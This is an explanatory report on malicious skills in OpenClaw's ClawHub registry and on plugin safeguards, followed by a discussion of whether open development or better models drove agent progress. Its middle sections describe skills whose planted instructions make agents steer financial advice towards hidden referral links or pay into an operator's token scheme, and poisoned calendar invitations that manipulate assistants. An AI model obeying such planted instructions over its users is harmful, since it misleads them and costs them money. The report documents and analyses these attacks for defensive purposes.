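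### The ClawHub campaigns of early 2026

The security community OpenSourceMalware found at least 14 malicious skills uploaded between 27 and 29 January, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub*. Most posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing digital wallets, and one appeared on ClawHub's front page. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that the number on ClawHub and GitHub together had passed 230 by 1 February.

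The researcher Paul McCarty published a longer investigation on OpenSourceMalware on 1 February and extended it over the next two days. He counted 386 malicious skills, all of which relied on the same server. Their most popular publisher, hightower6eu, had almost 7,000 downloads. McCarty said he contacted the OpenClaw team several times and that Steinberger replied that he had too much to do to address the issue. Most of the skills were still available when McCarty wrote.

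Koi Security, a company that tracks malicious add-ons, examined the entire registry at about the same time. Its researcher Oren Yomtov worked with Alex, an OpenClaw agent that had itself been installing skills from ClawHub. Koi Security's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills among the 2,857, and Yomtov checked every finding. The report attributes 335 of the malicious skills to a single campaign, which Koi Security named ClawHavoc.

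The attackers wrote professional-looking documentation for skills such as one that summarised YouTube videos. Under "Prerequisites", they claimed that the skill needed a helper program, which Windows users had to download and run and Mac users had to install by copying a command from another web page into their terminal. The supposed helper was malware. Windows users got software that recorded their keystrokes, and Mac users got Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer collects passwords, browser data, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Hacker News (2026) also covered the audit and the fake prerequisites.

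The disguises show whom the attackers wanted to reach. Koi Security counted 111 skills for cryptocurrency users and 57 for YouTube users. Another 29 had names similar to "ClawHub", to catch people who mistyped it, and 28 claimed to keep the user's software up to date. The six skills outside the main campaign were more varied. Two searched prediction markets as advertised but also gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Another, presented as a weather tool, sent the file containing the agent's access keys to a stranger.

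The maintainers acknowledged they could not review so many submissions in time. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish.

On 2 or 3 February, Steinberger added a way for users to report skills, according to Secure Blink's *Open Claw marketplace flooded with 341 malicious skills*. O'Reilly joined as the project's security representative and promised further measures. ClawHub then partnered with VirusTotal to screen skills, and removed these campaigns' skills or marked them as malicious. Once it began, the response was fairly quick for a project about ten weeks old, but it came after the attack, and attackers kept publishing. By 16 February, Koi Security had found 824 malicious skills among the more than 10,700 in the registry, including some that claimed to scan other skills for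 malware.

The totals overlap, so adding them up would count some packages more than once. The 1,184 packages in VPNCentral's headline, for instance, come from the Chinese security team Antiy CERT. It linked them to only 12 accounts, one of which had published 677, so a few people can evidently make a registry seem full of malicious packages.

The almost 7,000 downloads may have produced fewer victims, because some people download a skill and never follow its instructions, and publishers can fake the figures. Before joining the project, O'Reilly published a skill with a harmless back door and inflated its download count, and many real users then installed it. It may well have been the skill that Cisco tested. Still, the stealers were real, and Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* describes OpenClaw spreading from hobbyists' computers into corporate networks, where a stolen password can give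 access to much more than one person's email.

### What Unit 42 found from February to May

The attacks changed after ClawHub began screening skills. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, studied the registry from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Unit 42 is not entirely independent of Koi Security, whose product it recommends as part of Palo Alto Networks' own range. The five cases are more useful as examples of what attackers tried next than as evidence of how common such skills were.

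Three of the skills reused parts of earlier attacks. Two, published by one account on 17 May, posed as assistants for users of the trading site TradingView. They used the fake-prerequisite trick from ClawHavoc with a new server and a different program for stealing data from Macs. The third, omnicogg, claimed to connect the agent to services such as Reddit and Spotify, and delivered Atomic Stealer from the same server as the January campaign. The security company JFrog had disclosed omnicogg in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. The server from the January campaign was still active more than three months after researchers first exposed it.

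The other two skills made money without conventional malware. One, money-radar, offered advice on brokerages, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and money transfers to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Whenever somebody asked a financial question, the agent first downloaded a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website. Each entry included a referral link that earned the publisher a commission, and the skill's instructions required the agent to use these links every time. The publisher could change the list at any time to steer users towards the products that paid the highest commissions.

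Unit 42 regards this as a new, agent-specific form of a known fraud. In the older version, a criminal intercepts a link someone was already about to click and adds their own tracking code. Here the agent itself makes the recommendation, and the user thinks they are getting impartial expert advice.

A skill whose publisher openly disclosed earning commissions would be hard to call malicious, since comparison websites earn them too. Money-radar is worse because the user sees only the agent's advice, and the publisher can change what that advice is based on. Unit 42 had also seen the website in earlier campaigns that tricked people into pasting harmful commands. The publisher could have used the same channel for something worse than earning commissions, though Unit 42 does not report that they did.

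The other scheme, letssendit, involved many agents at once. When people installed the skill, their agents followed its instructions and paid the cryptocurrency SOL into the operator's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator bought a new token, SENDIT, at its lowest price before giving any to the agents. The token then went on sale to the public, and buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for genuine interest.

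The operator profits because each purchase raises the price of the next token. Suppose, for illustration, that the price in cents always equals the number of tokens already sold, and that holders can sell back at the same prices. Buying $q$ tokens when $s$ have already been sold then costs, in cents,

$$\int_s^{s+q} x \, dx = \frac{(s+q)^2 - s^2}{2}$$

The operator buys the first 100 tokens for $50. Later buyers take the next 200 for $400. When the operator sells all 100 tokens, the price falls from $3 to $2 and the operator receives $250. The later buyers would now get only $200 for all their tokens, so they have lost $200 on paper, the same amount the operator has gained. Real tokens follow other price curves, but whoever buys first and sells first has the same advantage.

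Unit 42 describes how the operator could repeat this with one token after another, but does not say how much anyone lost. After Unit 42 reported all five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that the chipmaker Nvidia would also help screen skills.

### Comparison with older plugin systems

People who have worked with package registries or browser extensions may find much of this familiar. Attackers have uploaded malicious packages to npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, and to its Python counterpart, PyPI. Researchers have identified 4,410 Chrome extensions that stole users' search queries. Koi Security itself says the method is always the same: attackers find a growing registry that lets almost anyone publish, imitate popular names, and target users with something worth stealing. *What CISOs Should Know* likewise traces many of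 OpenClaw's problems to excessive privileges, missing authentication and other classic failures.

The ClawHavoc attackers persuaded people to run a program by calling it a requirement. McCarty compares this method to ClickFix, an existing scam that uses a web page to trick visitors into infecting their own computers. The agent did little more than give people a reason to visit ClawHub. The same campaign could have run on a registry of ordinary desktop programs with equally lax rules, so ClawHavoc is good evidence that unchecked registries attract criminals but weaker evidence that agents make plugins more dangerous.

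Full access to the user's account isn't new either. Liu and colleagues compare skills with four other kinds of add-on, including plugins for code editors:

| | Browser extensions | Editor plugins | npm packages | MCP servers | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access for running code | Sandbox | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| When it loads | On demand | At installation | At installation | On demand | On demand |
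| Checks before publication | Moderate | Moderate | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Autonomy | None | Low | None | Varies | High |

Malicious npm packages and malicious skills can both read a user's files and passwords. Skills differ from npm packages mostly in the last row of the table. A package does what its code specifies when a program calls it, while an agent interprets a skill's instructions and decides when they apply. The table compares whole categories, so it leaves out much of the variation within them. Checks at ClawHub have also become stricter since December 2025, when Liu and colleagues collected their data from two other marketplaces.

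Autonomy matters most in the two financial schemes. An agent can give someone persuasive advice about where to open a bank account, or join a few hundred others in buying a token on their owners' behalf, which an npm package can't easily do. The consent gap is also wider for agents. A word processor's developers settle what it can do before they ship it, even though nobody approves its every action. An agent can combine a skill with tools that the skill's author had never heard of, as happened with the vet's three plugins.

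The same flexibility could also help defenders. An npm installer runs whatever a developer put in the package, whereas a model can read a skill first and refuse to follow it. By Koi Security's account, its audit began when Alex asked what was in the skills it was installing. A model that declined every suspicious prerequisite would have protected many people who let their agents handle the setup, but it would have been less help to those who pasted the command into the terminal themselves.

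Older registries are a less useful guide to reviewing skills like money-radar. Besides checking whether the skill sends data to places it shouldn't, as with any package, a reviewer would need to judge whether the brokerages it recommends are any good, and do so again each time the publisher changes the list.

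## The case for open code with restricted plugins

Reviewing every skill by hand is slow, and for a skill like money-radar it would never end. Some people therefore want to limit what a plugin can do once installed. Anyone could still read and change the harness and publish plugins. But a new plugin would start with very little access, and most users would see a stranger's upload only if they looked for one.

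Hardly anyone defends this whole position, but many people defend parts of it. Liu and colleagues call for capability-based permissions, which would limit a skill to the abilities someone had granted it. They also want mandatory vetting, which goes further because nobody could publish a skill without approval. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that marketplaces should assess a skill by what its files enable an agent to do, whatever its author declares. Other supporters have written software. The brothers Lazer and Gavriel Cohen built NanoClaw, the small rival to OpenClaw that Karpathy liked, around a container that separates the agent from the rest of the computer.

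A skill that finds free slots in the user's calendar and books appointments might include a script that reads invitation files and converts time zones. Its author would reasonably request shell access to run the script, but the request would look the same if the script also copied the user's saved passwords to a stranger's server. Even a skill without malicious code can create a risk, because anyone can send a calendar invitation. TechRadar's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* lists a poisoned invitation among the ways to manipulate an assistant with broad permissions.

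### Permissions that the harness enforces

A plugin's author lists what the plugin needs to access, the user approves the list, and the system blocks everything else. Phone apps work similarly when they ask for permission to use the camera.

The open standard for skills has a field where an author can name tools that the agent may use without asking. In at least one major agent, Pandey and colleagues report, this removes the confirmation prompts for those tools but leaves every other tool available, even though the field looks like a list of the only tools allowed. The agent can therefore use the shell whether or not the calendar skill's author lists it, and listing it removes a prompt that might have revealed the theft to the user.

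Few authors fill in the field. Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 listings on ClawHub and another marketplace, skillsmp, in July and August 2026, and half showed evidence that the skill could run shell commands. Of the 6,061 listings whose headers they could parse, only 770 declared any tools, and 59% of those declarations understated what the skill's files could do. About one listing in twenty therefore had a declaration that didn't understate the skill's abilities. Authors on ClawHub used the field roughly twice as often as those on skillsmp, but 88% of their declarations understated the skill's abilities, compared with 31% on skillsmp. The researchers used a language model to infer these abilities from the files, so some of the gaps may be its mistakes. They also left out the most popular skills, whose authors may be more careful.

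Earlier studies of Android apps found the opposite problem, with developers requesting more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. An Android app can't use a permission that its developer didn't request, while a skill's author loses nothing by leaving one out. If harnesses enforced the field, skill authors would probably start requesting too much as well.

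Enforcing the permission list would do little to restrict the calendar skill if "shell" were a single permission. Liu and colleagues print a sample skill whose author requests permission to read files and to run shell commands. The second permission makes the first redundant, since a shell command can read a file. A useful list would have to be much more specific, allowing the agent only to run one particular script, open invitation files and contact one calendar service.

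The harness would also have to identify which plugin an action belongs to. This is easy on a phone, which runs each app separately, but hard with a skill, because the agent carries out the skill's instructions itself, with its own access. The harness could restrict the whole session while the calendar skill is in use, but that would also restrict everything else the user wanted done.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, avoids this difficulty by attaching rules to actions instead of plugins. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes its open-source tool, which sends shell commands, Python code, MCP calls and network traffic through four checkpoints. The checkpoints block anything that no rule permits, and they share one history of the agent's actions. A rule can therefore stop web requests after the agent has read a file of customer data, whether through a shell command or a Python script.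 A similar rule, such as one forbidding texts to unknown numbers once the agent has read a public review, could have protected the vet with the three harmless plugins.

Marc Brooker, who explained the design for AWS, admits that these rules can look hard to read and write, but he thinks coding agents already write them well, and AWS supplies a skill for this. The rules don't apply to files that the user grants to the agent directly. Brooker also warns that the checkpoints add a lot of code that users must trust, and a bug in that code could let an agent get around the policy.

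OpenClaw's experience suggests he is right to worry. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws in the project, two of high severity and none critical. Some caused permissions to be lost partway through a request with several steps, and others let the agent use something different from what the harness had checked. OpenClaw has since fixed everything it could act on, but mistakes like these would make a permission list unreliable.

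### A sandbox around the script

A sandbox limits the damage a malicious skill can do, even if no one has worked out which skill is responsible. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, a documentation page from May 2026, the harness can run an agent's tools in a Docker container, an isolated environment. By default, the container has no network connection and a separate workspace. A malicious calendar script running there could not find the user's saved passwords or send them anywhere.

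Without network access, a legitimate script couldn't reach an online calendar either, so the user has to open the network. In *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, Thoughtworks, a consultancy that restricts OpenClaw on its own managed systems, recommends allowing only the domains the agent needs. It calls limits on outgoing traffic "the most underrated control". If only the calendar service were allowed, a malicious script couldn't contact the thief's server, but it could still write private details into an event and invite a stranger to it. Thoughtworks says there is no "magic sandbox", because users still have to decide what the agent may reach and what losses they can accept.

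OpenClaw's sandbox also has gaps by design. Code plugins run inside the Gateway, which is outside the sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't protect against a malicious plugin. Tools with "elevated" permission also run on the host computer. In one mode, OpenClaw sandboxes group chats but leaves the user's main conversation, where people probably ask about their appointments, on the host.

In NanoClaw, the container is part of the basic design. Gavriel Cohen says in TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes* that OpenClaw had connected things that already existed, and that he realized he could build a version secure enough for businesses. His company then agreed with Docker to run NanoClaw inside a microVM, a small virtual computer, so that an agent that escaped the container would face another barrier. Docker's president, Mark Cavage, says that "agents break the container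 model". Developers expect a container's contents to stay the same while it runs, but an agent immediately tries to install packages and change files.

OpenAI chose a looser compromise for Codex, its coding agent. *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that the built-in profile blocks the network and lets commands write inside the project folder, but they can read almost anything the user can. A stricter rule on reading would break many ordinary tasks, because programming tools need files from all over the disk. Under this profile, a hostile script might read a saved key but couldn't upload it directly. It could also tamper with a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox, which is one reason OpenAI also relies on the model's training.

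### Keeping login tokens out of reach

The calendar skill needs access to the calendar, but no script has to hold the login token. In OpenClaw's sandbox, a script usually would hold it. The container does not inherit keys from the host, so the user has to put a skill's key inside the container, where other scripts can probably read it too.

Strands Box gives the agent a placeholder instead of the real key. When the agent contacts the calendar service, a gateway outside the agent's control replaces the placeholder with the real key in the outgoing request. A script that copied every key it could find would get only the placeholder, which is useless anywhere else.

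OpenClaw 2.0 partly did this. According to TechSpot, it masks requests for credentials so that secrets never enter the chat history or the text the model reads, and it can use the password manager 1Password as a broker. But The Register pointed out in its August review that OpenClaw does not encrypt the passwords and keys it stores on disk. A script running without a sandbox might be able to read them.

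A placeholder protects the key but not the account, so a hostile skill can still have the agent delete every appointment while the session lasts. The calendar service will receive valid requests from a legitimate user. Security researchers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program with real authority that someone else has tricked into misusing it. Microsoft's advice to create accounts only for the agent helps, as does a token that covers one calendar and no email.

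### Known publishers and fixed versions

A registry could require publishers to prove who they are and to sign their skills. To sign a skill, the publisher computes a short fingerprint of its folder and combines it with a secret key. The harness computes the fingerprint again and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone changed even one character after the publisher signed it. The harness can also store the fingerprint of the version the user approved and reject any other version until the user approves it.

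Someone who broke into the calendar author's ClawHub account could upload a new version containing a password stealer, but they couldn't sign it without the author's secret key. Users who had locked their installation to the old version would keep it, though they would also miss security fixes until they approved an update. Requiring proof of identity would also have made the early ClawHub campaigns harder, since almost any GitHub account was enough to publish.

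A signature is no evidence that a skill is safe, though. The calendar skill's author may have been a thief all along, even with a verified name. A signature also covers only the files in the folder, so money-radar would have passed every signature check while its publisher changed the product list on a website.

OpenClaw 2.0 shows users where a plugin came from before they install it, according to TechSpot, and some approvals expire when an automation's behavior changes. Showing the plugin's origin helps users who look at it, but it doesn't block anything.

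### A small collection beside the open registry

ClawHub held more than 10,700 skills in mid-February. If each took two hours to read, one full-time reviewer would need about 12 years to read them all. A hundred skills would take five weeks, plus the time for updates. A project could therefore offer newcomers a small reviewed collection and keep the full registry, perhaps checked only by automated scanning, behind a setting. A collection of a hundred skills is realistic, since TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* says that some installations already come with over 100 prebuilt skills.

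A reviewer can also ask whether a skill needs what its author requests. If the harness can already convert time zones, the calendar skill needs neither the script nor shell access. None of the other controls would lead to their removal.

Restricting plugins would work only if OpenClaw stopped letting downloaded skills replace bundled ones of the same name. Otherwise a stranger's "calendar" skill could replace the reviewed one.

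### What the restrictions cost

Supporters of openness object that restrictions remove what makes these agents worth having. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher whom Fortune interviewed, says the fundamental tension is that more access makes an agent both more interesting and more dangerous. OpenClaw gave an example in its announcement of version 2.0. A user's brother messages to ask which iPad the user bought for their father. The user tells the agent to find out, and it searches the email for the receipt and replies to the brother. This task requires all three ingredients of Willison's trifecta: private data, an inbox full of strangers' text and a way to send messages. Strict rules would block the task or interrupt it with requests for approval.

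Some of the drawbacks are more mundane. OpenClaw's default sandbox lacks Node, a common program for running JavaScript, so a skill that depends on it fails until the user builds a different container. Installing packages also fails, because the sandbox has no network access.

They also fear that restrictions favour large publishers. If verification and review took ten hours for every version, a company with 50,000 users would hardly notice. The vet wrote her vaccination skill in an afternoon for herself and perhaps thirty colleagues, and she would probably leave it in the unreviewed registry, where few of them would find it. That would be a serious loss if, as von Hippel argued, people like her know things that no company does.

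Open code reduces the drawbacks of restricting plugins. Anyone can change the harness, so no single organisation has to control the collection of reviewed plugins. A veterinary association, for example, could keep one for its members. Users of a closed product have to accept the plugins the company chooses.

### OpenClaw's default settings

Critics also complain that people don't use optional controls. Suppose a sandbox stops 80% of attacks but only 10% of users turn it on. If attackers choose their victims at random, it prevents 8% of the harm. A weaker sandbox that stops half of attacks, but is on by default and left on by 80% of users, prevents 40%. The real gap may be wider, since people who turn on a sandbox are probably already careful about what they install.

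OpenClaw's documentation from May lists sandboxing as "off by default." TechSpot and The Register reported that version 2.0, released on 30 August, kept this default. The Register concluded that the release made OpenClaw easier for more people to run without making it secure by default. The foundation had cut or simplified much of the configuration and moved the rest out of the initial setup. This surely helps beginners, but they can now start using an agent with access to their files before they have heard of the sandbox.

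The default had probably not changed by the end of October either. ClawBeat's *I Gave OpenClaw Access to My Mac* (2026) reports that a tester, Parvez Mohammed, installed version 2026.9.3 on a Mac and found the setting "Default (Full Access)", which lets the agent run commands without asking. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises a second test, in which the agent read, changed and deleted files outside its workspace but refused to create one there. OpenClaw's security audit flagged the disabled sandbox as critical. Both ClawBeat articles are AI-written summaries of one person's tests, so they are weak evidence by themselves, but they agree with the reports from August. OpenClaw's short summary of version 2026.10.1 lists skill discovery, apps and backups, but no change to the sandbox.

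Organisations with security staff can add the missing controls themselves. OpenAI, for example, runs persistent agents with a sandbox, automatic review, agent identities and monitoring. But someone who installs OpenClaw at home to keep track of their children's school emails has only the protections in the default settings.

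## Whether openness or better models drove the progress

How much an agent project would lose by restricting outside contributors depends on how much they have improved it. OpenClaw grew from Steinberger working alone to more than 1,800 contributors in the five months to late April 2026, according to *ASTELD*, a classification of agent platforms (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026).

But the models behind OpenClaw were also improving over the same months. OpenClaw first appeared on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, gives that model about 150 points and Claude Opus 4.7, released in mid-April, about 156. Someone who installed OpenClaw in December and never updated it, but switched to each new Claude model, would probably have had a better agent by spring.

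### Activity, stars and downloads

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) traces OpenClaw's growth through the project's history and three snapshots of ClawHub. Developers made 2,151 commits (saved changes to the code) in December 2025 and 16,832 in May 2026, but only 7,124 in June. New pull requests peaked earlier, at 16,859 in March, and contributors had opened at least 54,118 in total by mid-July. ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings on 20 March to 65,175 on 22 June, a net gain of about 350 a day. Over the next three weeks, the gain fell to about 130 a day.

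The numbers of commits and pull requests don't show that OpenClaw got better. A developer who adds a feature and then removes it because it broke something has made two commits and left the program as it was. The 54,118 pull requests also include those that maintainers rejected.

Stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again, are an even less direct measure of improvement. OpenClaw passed the Linux kernel in February, with about 224,000 stars to Linux's 218,000, but this isn't evidence that the three-month-old assistant was better engineered. AutoGPT, one of the 15 agent frameworks that Zhang and colleagues studied, gained almost 112,000 stars in April 2023 after videos of it spread on social media. It often got stuck in loops that used up its users' credit with model providers, and more than 65% of its early contributors had stopped contributing within 90 days.

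Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer to count contributors per 1,000 stars. LangChain had about 41 and AutoGPT about 9. They also flagged as anomalous 28% of the stars for Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, mostly because those stars came from brand-new accounts with empty profiles. OpenClaw wasn't in the study, but its 1,800 contributors and 360,000 stars in late April would give it about 5 contributors per 1,000 stars, near the bottom of the list. It would be unfair to read much into that, since LangChain is a library for programmers and many people who starred OpenClaw only wanted an assistant.

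Contributor numbers are more informative, though a person who once corrected a typo counts as much as someone who has worked on a project for years. In the frameworks study, on average more than half of early contributors never came back. Microsoft's Agent Framework had the highest return rate, at 69%, but 58% of its early contributors appeared to have ties to Microsoft. Much of the steady work on open projects may therefore be paid.

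Downloads are a poor guide to the quality of skills for a similar reason. Xiong and Zhang counted 62 million downloads on ClawHub, and the top tenth of skills had 47% of them. Among skills published by 20 March, the more popular ones were less likely to still be listed in July, after adjusting for age. Only 465 of about 31,000 had disappeared, so this pattern concerns a small minority, but it would be surprising if downloads tracked quality. Updates are more direct evidence of improvement, and Xiong and Zhang found that only 41% of listings had more than one version.

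### The same model in different harnesses

To find out what the harness contributes, researchers can run one model in several harnesses on the same tasks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, did this with 87 tasks from fields such as finance, science and office work, with and without skills that experts had selected. For three models, they compared the vendor's own harness with OpenHands, an open-source one:

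| Model | Harness | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex (OpenAI) | 46.8% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | 43.0% | 61.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI (Google) | 36.0% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% |

Without skills, OpenHands scored about 5 points higher than the vendor's harness with GPT-5.5 and only 1 or 2 points lower with the other models. With skills, it scored 8 points lower with Claude and Gemini. The vendors' advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how their harnesses find and use skills, which an open project could presumably match.

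A much larger gap appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that an agent has to explore turn by turn. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's model in two harnesses. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. At the maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the other. (The 99.9% in many headlines came from a lower effort setting.)

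The harness clearly mattered a lot here, but community development had little to do with it. OpenAI designed both features for its own models and had already described their effect in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Outside developers can switch the features on but can't read the hidden reasoning or redesign how it works.

The same numbers show why "how much was the model and how much the harness?" may have no single answer. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the standard harness. Replacing the model first and the harness second gives

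$$98.6 - 7.8 = \underbrace{(62.7 - 7.8)}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{(98.6 - 62.7)}_{\text{harness}} = 54.9 + 35.9$$

If the harness changed first and OpenAI's settings tripled Sol's 7.8%, the score would reach about 23%. The harness would then account for about 16 points and the model for 75. Both calculations are correct. About 20 points come from having the new model and the new harness together, so crediting those points to either one is arbitrary.

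A more basic problem with most harness comparisons is that an agent's score varies between identical runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this variation by running seven models on software repairs in three harnesses, then repeating the runs. They used Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a shell and almost nothing else. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the same harness.

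Averaged over the seven models, Claude Code was 1.5 points ahead of OpenCode on those tasks, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Particular models did show real differences. On a larger set of tasks, OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, whose responses often hit a length limit that OpenCode did not handle. With a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

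*PolyWorkBench* tested OpenClaw itself, alongside Claude Code, Codex and one other harness, on long office-style tasks in several languages.

*PolyWorkBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 completed 92% of tasks in the Claude Code harness and 70% in Codex, while GLM-5.1 performed almost the same in every harness. The open-weights model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed 79% in Claude Code and 67% in OpenClaw, its worst harness. That is one model on one benchmark, but the result gives no sign that thousands of contributions had put OpenClaw ahead of other harnesses.

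Older studies found even bigger gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a coding harness and 34% in a general-purpose one. Some of these gaps reflect how well the harness was connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han mention a harness that scored 19% with a minimal connection and 73% with a complete one.

Companies that make both the model and the harness have an advantage because they can train the model in that harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes a training method that improved one Qwen model by 22.6 points in Codex but by only 0.6 in Qwen Code, the harness it had presumably already learned to use. OpenClaw's contributors can adapt their harness to Claude, but they can't train the model.

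### Different models in the same harness

Changing the model usually makes more difference than changing the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that mini-SWE-agent solved 52.8% of a set of coding tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. This harness does so little that nearly all of the improvement must come from the model. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest tasks, depending on the harness, while the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B passed 10 to 15.

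They also cite a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, on which five harnesses with the same model differed by at most 4.9 points and twelve models in the same harness differed by up to 16.8. The gap between models was larger partly because more models than harnesses were tested. If scores were drawn at random from one normal distribution, the range among twelve would be, on average, about 1.4 times the range among five. Here it was 3.4 times as large, so the models probably varied more than the harnesses, although most of these results come from single runs.

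Supporters of openness could answer that models can be open too. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weights models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of three months and an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The last estimate covers a narrower set of skills, so these figures don't establish that the gap is growing.

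A four-month lag is short, but it means open-weight models have followed the frontier rather than set it. We can infer little from it about community development, because companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai train these models themselves and release them when they are finished. Outside contributors don't submit changes to a model's parameters as they do to OpenClaw's code.

Users who make their agent fully open by replacing Claude with the best open-weights model give up about four months of progress. They give up more if they run the model at home, because the largest models need far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card reached the performance of frontier models within a year.

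### Ideas that crossed between open and closed products

Open projects such as OpenClaw adopted the skill format from Anthropic, and other people then wrote most of the skills. When Li, Liu and colleagues assembled their benchmark, they counted about two million skills in public collections, though some were probably duplicates.

Ideas have also moved from open projects to companies, through Microsoft's Scout, Tencent's OpenClaw-based services and Steinberger's move to OpenAI. Open projects have built on each other too. CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, started out on top of LangChain, and later frameworks added loop limits and human approval steps, which AutoGPT had lacked. Li, Shu and colleagues classified more than 50 derivatives of OpenClaw and found that their developers had mostly changed its security, how it executes tasks and where it runs. Critics had found OpenClaw weak in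 these areas, so the freedom to fork it let other developers work on problems that the original project had been slow to address.

All this copying makes the effect of openness hard to see. Suppose open development improves an agent by 10 points in a year, and closed rivals copy 80% of the improvement. Someone comparing the products at the end of the year would find a gap of 2 points and might conclude that openness had achieved little, when it had improved both. The same problem arises when open projects adopt closed companies' inventions. If Anthropic had kept the skill format to itself, Claude Code might look better against OpenClaw today, but agents in general would probably be worse.

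### Maintainers and AI-written pull requests

Better models can also slow open projects down by adding to the pull requests waiting for already overstretched maintainers. OpenClaw received about 540 pull requests a day in March. At ten minutes each, reading them all would have taken 18 people working full-time for the month.

The number of AI-written pull requests is more of a problem than their quality. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 9,428 pull requests that AI agents wrote for 489 popular Python projects. Maintainers accepted 77% of them, with rates ranging from 90% for Codex to 38% for Devin, another coding agent. The accepted changes were no more likely to introduce bugs than those written by people. But the data end in November 2025 and cover only about 19 pull requests per project. In March, OpenClaw received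 more than 19 in an average hour, from people and agents together.

*From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,240 open-source projects whose developers had published their conversations with AI assistants. After developers began using the assistants, projects tended to gain active contributors and rely less on a few people for code, though discussion stayed concentrated among a few people. The researchers found no broad decline in code quality or in the share of pull requests accepted. Most of the projects were small, so the findings are weak evidence about projects where hundreds of newcomers arrive every day.

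Fang and colleagues also surveyed developers, who thought other people's AI-written code was harder to maintain than their own. Only 25 replied, but their view is plausible, because a maintainer who didn't prompt the agent has to work out from the code what it was meant to do.

A company can stop its staff from writing more code than it can review. An open project can also turn contributions away, but it then loses some of the variety that was supposed to be its advantage. In *ASTELD*, Li and colleagues describe an "open-source speed paradox", in which OpenClaw developed faster than it could organise its security. They point to four days in March when a public tracker added nine entries about OpenClaw's flaws. Pull requests also peaked that month, though nobody has shown that one caused the other.

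### The comparison that is missing

A fairly simple experiment could separate OpenClaw's own progress from that of its models. Researchers would run the January 2026 and current versions of OpenClaw, each with a January model and a current one, and give all four combinations the same tasks several times. If the old version did about as well as the new one when both used the current model, months of contributions would have added little to what the agent can do.

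This still wouldn't show what *openness* had contributed, because a company might have made the same improvements with its own staff. Measuring its contribution would require two teams to start from the same code, with the same models and budget. One would accept changes and plugins from anyone, the other would accept none from outsiders, and neither could copy the other. After six months, researchers would compare the two agents.

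Nobody appears to have published either experiment. The second would be expensive, and no company has an obvious reason to pay for it. Even the first needs many tasks. Liu and Han calculate that 445 tasks are enough to detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Because the number required grows with the inverse square of the difference, detecting 2 points would take about 2,800. Running each task twice with each of the four combinations would take more than 22,000 attempts.

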